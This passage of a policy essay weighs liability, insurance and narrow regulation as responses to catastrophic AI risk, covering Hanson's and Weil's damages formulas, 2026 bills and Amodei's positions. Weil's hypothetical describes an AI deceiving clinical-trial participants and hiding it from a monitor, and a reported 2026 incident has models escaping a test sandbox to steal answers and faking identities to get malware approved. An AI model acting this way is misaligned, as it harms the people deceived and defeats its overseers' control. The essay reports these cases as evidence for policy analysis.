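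But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases an AI model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm. If the model might kill ten million people instead, the company still expects to pay $100 million. As an article in Noema puts it, the company then has "no further reason to care" about making the disaster worse.

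After human extinction the company would pay nothing at all, because no victims would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear them. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay *judgment-proof*. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation. (Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, from car accidents to medical malpractice.)

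The company's owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but probably not enough. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion, but the expected loss is $80 billion, counting only the 8 billion people now alive.

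Ordinary liability also has trouble with smaller AI accidents. Under a *negligence* standard, a victim must show that the defendant failed to take a reasonable precaution. A court will ask whether a driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. If nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system safe, a victim will struggle to name the precaution its developer should have taken. Hanson and Weil therefore both favour *strict liability*, under which defendants must pay for harm they caused even if they were careful. Courts already apply it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. But strict liability alone would still leave the company unable to pay the damages in the worst case.

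### Hanson's formula

Hanson and Weil's proposed fix is to charge companies for near misses, which are real but limited harms that arose in a way that could have led to catastrophe. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson argues that the extreme scenario requires so many specific things to go wrong that cases where only some of them do should be much more common. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being able to do much damage. If companies expect to pay heavily for these accidents, the precautions they take should also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

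Hanson would set the damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm the victims suffered, M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a multiplier above 1. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it worked on a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
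- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from people other than its owners

Suppose an AI agent causes $10 million of harm, five of the conditions contributed, M is also $10 million, and F is 2. The company owes $20 million × 2^5, or $640 million. Each further condition would double that amount. The choice of F affects the amount even more, as the table shows for the same harm.

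| Conditions that contributed | F = 1.5 | F = 2 | F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2 | $45 million | $80 million | $180 million |
| 5 | $152 million | $640 million | $4.9 billion |
| 8 | $513 million | $5.1 billion | $131 billion |

The fixed sum M makes a close call expensive even if it hurt almost nobody. If an AI met all eight conditions but did only $1,000 of damage before its owners stopped it, they would owe about $2.6 billion with F at 2. But M also means that the owners would owe just over $10 million for $1,000 of damage even if none of the conditions were present. Hanson proposes the rule only for "certain AI-mediated harms", and a legislature would have to define those harms carefully, for instance by requiring at least three conditions.

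Hanson hoped that people who agreed on a rule of this kind could "just argue over the particular values" of M and F. That might not be much easier than arguing over the probability of foom, since someone who expects foom will want F to be 3 or more, while someone who thinks it a fantasy will want F close to 1. But both can accept the same structure, and if the sceptic is right, few accidents will meet many of the conditions.

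### Weil's formula

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm and sue. The system had aims its owners didn't intend, and they couldn't have been sure that those aims would come to light through such limited harm.

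Suppose the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in *punitive damages*, on top of the $100,000. The company would thus pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe that could destroy both the company and the courts.

Cases will often differ in how closely they are related to the catastrophe. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the total among them. He calls the expected uninsurable harm N, but since N already stands for Hanson's count of conditions, U is clearer here:

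S = U × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. CP is the harm that plaintiff suffered, and CT is all the compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. EP is an *elasticity* that measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

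For example, a one in a million chance of human extinction gives a U of $80 billion. A plaintiff who lost $10 million out of a total of $200 million has a share of 5%. If the injury came from deliberate deception by the AI, its elasticity might be one and a half times the average, which would make the award $80 billion × 0.05 × 1.5, or $6 billion. A plaintiff who lost the same amount because the AI misread a date might get almost nothing extra, because preventing that mistake would do little to prevent extinction.

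The formula also gives companies a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe in particular. If a company halves every ordinary harm but leaves that risk unchanged, each plaintiff's share stays the same, and so does the punitive total. If it halves U, the punitive total halves, even if ordinary accidents are as common as before.

The size of the awards depends on how juries measure CT. Suppose the system had a one in ten chance of doing $200 million of harm before its owners withdrew it, and it did. If CT is the expected harm, $20 million, then a plaintiff who lost $10 million has a 50% share, and all the awards together come to ten times U. That total is correct, because the company had only a one in ten chance of having to pay it. But Weil suggests that juries could estimate CT by adding up the harm that the system actually did. That is easier and would bring the total down to U, but the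 company would then have expected to pay only a tenth of the cost of the risk it took. Weil's clinical trial example has the same problem, unless an accident of that kind was bound to happen.

### Counting conditions or estimating risk

Hanson's rule might produce a much smaller award for the clinical trial than Weil's. The AI was an agent and deceived people, so at least two of the conditions apply. One could argue either way about whether it worked on a wide scope of tasks and whether its owners monitored it negligently. With H and M each at $10 million and F at 2, the damages are between $80 million and $320 million, compared with about $2 billion under Weil's rule. For the damages to reach $2 billion, F would have to be about 3.2 if all four conditions applied and 10 if only two did.

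In the AXRP interview, Weil called Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, although an AI that fights its owners for control is surely more alarming than one that handles many kinds of tasks. Many of the conditions are also matters of degree, so a jury would have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counts. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts it would limit their discretion by much. If three of the eight conditions are arguable and F is 2, the highest defensible award is eight times the lowest.

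But a factor of eight is small beside the disagreement about U. Two experts who put the chance of extinction at one in a million and one in a thousand would give juries figures a thousand times apart. Weil proposes testing the model to narrow the disagreement. For each way the AI might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so, the chance that it would try if it could, and the harm that would follow. The expected harm, added up over all the ways they have thought of, is a lower limit on U. They would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before the accident. Knowing how the system failed helps them choose what to investigate, but it shouldn't by itself raise the estimate.

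Hanson disliked making policy depend on anyone's risk estimates, as Weil's formula does. Weil replies that any programme for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen the system fail. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it is less persuasive against Hanson, since a jury can count how many of his conditions were met without estimating how likely extinction is.

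The two approaches could be combined. Weil's list of warning signs for evaluators overlaps heavily with Hanson's conditions. It includes deception, self-modification, broad capabilities and resistance to being shut down. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested looking for a simple formula that approximates Weil's but leaves juries little to decide. Weil thought this would be very valuable and that a legislature could write it into law, but he didn't think anyone yet knew enough to design it.

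### Is the rule cheap if the risk is low?

The argument for calling the rule narrow is that if advanced AI is safe, there should be few near misses, and companies should pay little. This holds reasonably well for the damages themselves, but the argument has weakened since 2023. The leading AI models now work as agents on a wide range of tasks and help to develop their successors, so an ordinary accident could easily meet three of Hanson's conditions. With H and M each at $10 million and F at 2, the company would owe $160 million for an accident that had nothing to do with foom.

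Compulsory insurance, which Hanson and Weil both want, is the larger worry, because its cost depends on what insurers believe about the risk. If the true chance of a $10 billion claim is 1 in 10,000 a year, a fair premium would be $1 million. But an insurer with no records to go on might charge as if the chance were 1 in 100, making the premium $100 million. Someone required to buy the insurance would have to pay that even if they thought the risk was much smaller.

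In a Bayesian Investor post on foom liability, Peter McCluskey considered what would happen if countries agreed to require strict liability for foom-like accidents. He wanted the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He describes his probabilities as vague intuitions.

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell cover, courts keep raising awards, and governments enforce the requirement completely |
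| Leaky ban | 55% | Large companies postpone risky training, while clever start-ups find ways around the definition of risky research |
| Goldilocks | 10% | Premiums fall as companies become safer, and advanced AI arrives a year or two later |
| Oligopoly | 10% | A handful of companies can afford cover, and insurers learn little about safety |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies carry on regardless of the cost, or insure themselves |

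McCluskey also worried that China might see the rule as an attempt to keep it out of AI, and respond by blockading Taiwan. He treated this as a version of the leaky ban.

On these figures, the rule has a 60% chance of working as some kind of ban, so McCluskey did not expect it to be narrow. The leaky ban would give safety researchers perhaps one to five more years, but it would also raise the risk that reckless developers would build the most advanced systems, and he couldn't say whether the world would be safer overall. He put the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5%. He still thought the rule well worthwhile, because he considered the danger serious and expected a pause or an outright ban to be worse.

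Someone less worried might disagree. In the running example, suppose an "important" benefit means preventing 30% of a loss of 10,000. A 5% chance of that benefit is worth as much as preventing 1.5% of the loss for certain, or 150. If the rule costs only 2, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1.3%, about twenty times the break-even probability for the narrow measure as planned. If delay adds a side cost of 50, the rule breaks even at about 35%. McCluskey's guesses may be far too pessimistic, but anyone who calls foom liability a robust policy needs a reason to expect something closer to Goldilocks.

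McCluskey also made a good case for insurance, one that doesn't depend on getting the damages right. He was more worried about a company that was overconfident about safety than about one that would knowingly train a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thought the overconfident company would still respond to the price of insurance against a medium-sized accident. Weil argues similarly that compulsory insurance brings a more cautious decision-maker, the insurer, into the process. A chief executive who thinks the danger is imaginary still can't deploy the system without either a policy or enough capital to do without one.

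### Would there be any near misses?

The approach fails if catastrophe comes without warning. An AI able to take over might behave perfectly until it was sure of success, so its developer would never pay anything. Weil acknowledges this in *The limits of liability* (2024), and says that governments would need other policies for such dangers. He adds that the approach can work with few near misses. In principle there need not be any, as long as companies expect that a near miss would probably come before a catastrophe, and take precautions to avoid it.

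Several incidents in the summer of 2026 are evidence that at least some AI systems fail in limited ways first. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment in July, with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they believed the test answers were stored. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. One model invented identities to trick a person into approving an update that contained malware.

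These incidents also show how hard such cases would be for a court. None of them caused substantial harm, so there was little to sue over. If the clean-up at Hugging Face cost $1 million, OpenAI would owe between $88 million and $352 million under Hanson's rule with M at $10 million and F at 2, depending on whether a jury counted three conditions or five. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, which OpenAI had not agreed to. Under Weil's formula, a company that was the only victim would receive the whole of U, possibly tens of billions of dollars, for modest harm. In a note added in 2024, Hanson said that victims shouldn't get much more than their due and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". Several American states already take a share of punitive damages, so there is some precedent for this.

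Heavy damages may also lead companies to eliminate near misses without removing the underlying danger. For example, a developer could train its AI not to deceive patients in clinical trials without addressing what led it to deceive them. Weil's elasticity is meant to deal with this by assigning the largest awards to accidents whose prevention would also prevent catastrophe. But a company that eliminates all compensable accidents pays nothing under either formula, however large U is.

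A company might save even more by not monitoring its AI. Under Hanson's rule, this adds one condition, negligent monitoring. But without good records, a plaintiff may be unable to prove that the AI deceived anyone, that its values changed, or that it resisted control. Poor monitoring could add one condition and hide three, which would cut the bill by three quarters if F is 2. A legislature could fix this by giving negligent monitoring more weight than the other conditions, or by presuming that the other three conditions were met when records are missing.

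### What courts and insurers can bear

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a careful company that is strictly liable has acted with neither. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be lawful. The ratio is 63 to 1 in the example of Hanson's rule and 200 to 1 in Weil's clinical trial.

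*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is a precedent on the other side. The court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Weil thinks that courts are unlikely to make the change themselves, but that a state legislature could remove the recklessness requirement by statute. A statute would also give companies fair notice of what they might owe, which is one of the main concerns behind the due process limits. A fixed formula like Hanson's would give clearer notice than a jury's estimate of U.

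Insurers' limited capacity is harder to fix with a statute. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to have a maximum of around $10 billion, which is an eighth of U for a one in a million chance of extinction. For a 1% chance, U would be $800 trillion. A company that could raise $100 billion from all sources could pay U in full only if the chance of extinction was below about 1 in 800,000. Above that level, the company is judgment-proof for the near miss too, so reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% would not reduce the damages it pays.

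So the rule gives the most accurate incentives when the danger is small, although its supporters are mostly thinking of a large one. It would still do some good at higher risks, because a company that faces bankruptcy after any near miss has a strong reason to avoid one. McCluskey guessed that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. Compulsory insurance could help by stopping a company whose risk no insurer would cover, but the rule would then work more like a licence than a charge for harm.

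Weil is less worried about erratic juries, because a company's caution depends on how much it expects to pay, and errors in both directions will cancel out if juries aren't biased on average. This works if a jury is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low. But people who disagree about AI risk tend to disagree by factors of ten. If juries are equally likely to award ten times U or a tenth of U, the average award is about five times U. A company would then be far too cautious, unless it expected to go bankrupt before paying the higher figure.

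Companies could also move to countries with weaker rules, or have so few assets to lose in the victims' country that a judgment there would not matter. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, so the rule would do little to restrain an AI project that a state has taken over.

### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging companies for the uninsurable risk before anything goes wrong. Trout doubts that courts could find accidents that reliably predict extinction, or estimate the connection consistently. The signal to companies would also be so indirect that they might spend their money on lawyers instead of safety.

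Under Trout's scheme, every developer of AI models above a certain size would have to buy cover from the government and pay a fee for each *training run*, the process that produces a new model. The fee would depend on how much computing power the run used and on the estimated probability of disasters at that level of computing power. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

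Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would counter this with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that the economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a higher score if it is more common than the group predicted. If 20% of experts choose "above 1%" when the group predicted only 10%, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.7. If 30% choose "below 0.01%" when the group predicted 60%, that answer scores about −0.7. An expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Trout would also exclude a developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and make sure that most of those surveyed were independent.

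The fees would go back into safety research through *quadratic financing*, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four companies give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, with the government paying the other $12 million. Research that helps the whole industry therefore gets much more support than research that helps one firm.

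The great advantage of Trout's scheme over near-miss liability is that it works even if a catastrophe would come without warning. But it is much less narrow, because companies pay whether or not anything goes wrong, and the fee depends directly on the experts' estimates. If the experts put the chance of extinction from one training run at one in a million, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $80 billion. At one in a thousand it would be $80 trillion, and the scheme would amount to a ban. A survey method can make experts report their beliefs honestly, but it can't make those beliefs correct, so sceptics could still object to the fee. Trout notes that governments are as judgment-proof as anyone else after an existential catastrophe, so "insurance" is a slightly misleading name for a tax on risk.

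### The nuclear precedent

For catastrophes whose damages could still be paid, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends following the American rules for nuclear power. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires a plant's operator to carry insurance and caps its total liability. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

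Trout wants AI developers to be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, and it would be capped to keep insurance premiums affordable. The cap need not encourage recklessness, because a company's wealth already limits what it can pay. A cap set well above that wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company pay more than it would now. Trout argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably make companies do less AI work without making them more careful. People who think the danger is great might consider less AI work a good result.

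Trout expects the main benefit to come from insurers. Nuclear accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on past claims, so they employ engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also formed an institute that inspects its members and shares lessons among them. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

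Cyber insurers have been less useful. CSIS discusses work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that these insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They may even have helped to finance criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms. Trout thinks catastrophe insurance is different, because the risks are so large that insurers have to pool their money and therefore won't compete. That is plausible, but the nuclear industry had a few dozen operators using well-understood machines at known sites, whereas CSIS points out that a fault in one widely used AI model could cause losses for thousands of businesses at once, with no single place to inspect.

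Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so it matters less if the operator doesn't bear the cost of the worst accident. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he thinks developers should bear as much of that cost as possible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a related worry that state-backed compensation lets companies keep the profits while the public takes the losses. An accident can cost far more than the cap. The Japanese government's 2016 estimate for Fukushima included well over $100 billion for compensation and decontamination alone, many times what the first two American layers would pay.

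### Bills and policies in 2026

No government has adopted a rule like Hanson's or Weil's, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most powerful AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Businesses that only use the models would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

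In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute explains that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies hold the evidence. The bill would solve that problem, but not the one Hanson and Weil were addressing. It doesn't charge for near misses or require insurance, so a company would still have no financial reason to care whether a disaster killed a million people or everyone. The bill may also be broader than it looks, because a developer reaches the threshold if its models cause 100 deaths over twelve months, even in separate accidents. A model that hundreds of millions of people consult about their health could do that without any catastrophe in the usual sense.

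An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, took the opposite approach. It would have exempted a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol, and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant death or serious injury to 100 people, or $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through conduct by an AI that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would therefore have removed liability for carelessness in the same cases that narrow measures are meant to cover.

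OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) shows that it never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted a law on transparency and audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes.

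The Trump administration has also turned to liability, mostly as an alternative to new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than regulation. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Enforcing this would make near misses harder to hide. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. Even if courts settled that question, existing law would still not make anyone pay for the largest disasters.

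### Insurers withdraw

While politicians put more weight on liability, insurers have been reducing their exposure to it. CSIS cites an April 2026 report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. A few specialists sell AI cover, but generally for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, which is 3% of the smallest amount McCluskey had in mind. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

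Most of these exclusions concern businesses that use AI, so someone might still insure a developer against catastrophe. But they make McCluskey's bans seem more likely and his Goldilocks scenario less likely. If a legislature required $10 billion of cover tomorrow, developers would probably have to insure themselves or stop. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) urges the federal government to extend its terrorism pricing exercise to AI, which would give insurers a starting point.

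Several proposals would add public money. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop but introduce it in stages. These plans would make insurance easier to buy, and so make a liability rule cheaper for careful developers. They would also bring back moral hazard, unless the government charged riskier companies more. The old nuclear scheme didn't do this. Trout notes that its fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely.

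Other writers would have the AI companies insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the whole industry share whatever a bankrupt member can't pay, which would give each company a reason to watch its rivals and slow down a dangerous race. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research. Trout has a professional interest in such schemes, since he is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance (disclosed in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, 2026).

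A mutual would know far more about AI development than an outside insurer, but it couldn't spread the risk widely. If five companies each contributed $2 billion, it would have $10 billion, about as much as the largest policies now available. So its value would mostly be in making its members more careful, but companies that judge each other may prefer to be lenient. Trout attributes the success of the nuclear operators' institute partly to the constant threat of government intervention if it failed. AI companies face a less predictable threat from an administration that restricted two of Anthropic's models through export controls in 2026 but has rejected new safety rules.

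## When is a narrow measure too little?

Liability rules and triggers keep a measure's burden small for people who doubt the danger, but a small burden is enough reason to choose it only while the probability of catastrophe is low. In the running example, the broad measure becomes the better choice once that probability passes 1.96%, so a narrow measure that was a good choice can become a serious mistake if new evidence raises the probability above that level.

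Crossing the line may not take much evidence. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is two times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than it is otherwise doubles the odds of catastrophe. That is enough for someone who starts at 1%. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs an observation that is 20 times more likely, and someone who starts at 0.01% needs one that is 200 times more likely.

The line can also move. If the broad measure costs 50 instead of 100, it becomes the better choice at 0.96%. If the narrow measure prevents 10% of the loss instead of 30%, the line falls to 1.4%.

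Many estimates for AI are far above these figures, including most of those in the University of Queensland's expert survey. But the 1.96% comes from invented costs, so we can't use it to choose an AI policy. To do that, we need to look at what real narrow measures leave undone.

### Screening DNA orders

Honest customers barely notice DNA screening. Suppliers compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses and toxins. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and they can refuse the order.

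Screening also seems fairly cheap. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders under their own rules since 2009, and the non-profit project SecureDNA gives away its screening software. Much of the remaining cost is staff time spent on matches that turn out to be harmless. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American firms already follow the standards in a bill now before the Senate.

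Suppose screening every order cost $100 million a year, and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If screening stopped one attempt in ten, it would break even if the annual probability of an attempt were 1 in 10,000. If it stopped one in a hundred, the probability would have to be 1 in 1,000. People with very different views about bioterrorism could accept that the risk is at least 1 in 10,000, but some of them would doubt that it is as high as 1 in 1,000, so their agreement depends heavily on how well screening works.

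There is good reason to doubt that screening of DNA orders works well at present. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. An update partly fixed this problem, catching about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

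Incomplete coverage may be a bigger problem. The consortium has estimated that its members make up about 80% of the market, but a careful attacker would order from the other 20%. Some laboratories can also make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) urged the White House to seek clearer authority from Congress over these machines and over buyers without federal funding.

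American rules on nucleic acid screening have weakened. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a Biden-era requirement tied to federal research money. President Trump rescinded the order behind that requirement in January 2025. In May, he told the White House science office to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the office that it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. The Congressional Research Service couldn't find out either, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress.

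In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would make screening compulsory. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes that the bill would cover every supplier selling to American customers and would test their defences with simulated attacks. Suppliers would also have to verify customers' identities and help detect orders split between companies. Fines would reach $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill.

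The bill would bind many more companies than the current framework, but it would still be narrow, because it would change so little for honest customers. If screening does too little, the first remedy is to make it complete, but even complete screening would do nothing about natural pandemics, laboratory accidents or governments that make their own DNA. An earlier text of the bill from Cotton's office describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a fuller biosecurity strategy. Better vaccines and cleaner indoor air would help against all these dangers, but they cost far more.

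### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. Lawmakers kept them narrow in three ways.

The first limit is computing power. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly five times the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. New York and Illinois followed the same general design. The second limit is revenue. The heaviest duties fall only on developers that earn more than $500 million a year.

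The third limit is the type of harm. California's law covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The law leaves lost jobs, biased decisions and breaches of privacy to other laws.

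Large developers have to publish their safety procedures, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to a comparison of the laws by the accounting firm KPMG. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois goes further and requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

There is very little direct evidence about what this costs. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, found that AI rules could cost billions of dollars across the economy. But he drew on estimates for other rules that affect far more businesses, including changes to California's privacy law. If complying with the three laws cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion.

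Small companies may still bear some of the burden of rules aimed at large ones. Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier. In California, a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also publish some basic information and report incidents.

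The limits can also exclude the wrong companies. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* cites a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that a computing threshold could cover harmless systems and miss smaller, riskier ones. It will miss more of the risky ones as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about a ninth of that in two years, and the law will no longer cover it.

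A revenue threshold has a similar gap, because it could miss a company like Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in 2025, before it had sold a product. Regulating how people use AI, instead of who builds it, would not obviously be lighter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument that such rules can burden developers just as heavily, because higher compliance costs discourage customers from adopting AI.

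The three laws impose a light enough burden to count as narrow, but they may not prevent much. They mostly produce information, and a regulator who reads an alarming report still needs some other power to act on it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that meets the threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable as long as further measures follow in time.

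### Amodei's change of position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this kind of law and then decided that it wasn't enough. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible. He wrote that rules can destroy economic value and bind people who doubt the danger, and that the doubters might be right. Rules should therefore impose "the least burden necessary to get the job done", which is close to the definition of a minimal policy.

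He also feared that detailed rules would cover the wrong things. He later explained that he had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. When a company writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks can be missing from the list. So he supported transparency laws first, and stronger rules later if stronger evidence appeared.

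By June he thought it had. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he wrote that the risks were now "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers.

He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four risks:

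- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block a model only if it presented an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism. The proposal is much broader than transparency, since every large model would have to be tested and some safe ones might fail. It is still narrower than a general power to approve or reject AI products, because it is limited to four risks.

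The change is consistent with what Amodei wrote in January, when he made stronger rules depend on stronger evidence. It also shows a difficulty with that condition. The June evidence was strong only for cyberattacks, but he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. If he had waited for equally good evidence of those risks, a law might have come too late, because he expects Congress to take up to several years to act. He admitted that the actions governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology.

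In September he went further with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out principles for a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. In ten months, the head of a leading AI company had moved from supporting limited rules to calling for the whole industry to slow down.

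Amodei has commercial interests here, and Anthropic might find a testing regime easier to satisfy than smaller rivals would. But a law that slowed the leading companies would also be expensive for Anthropic, so self-interest doesn't explain the change very well. Anthropic's lobbying was weaker than his essays, which is a better reason for caution.

### The leaked draft bill

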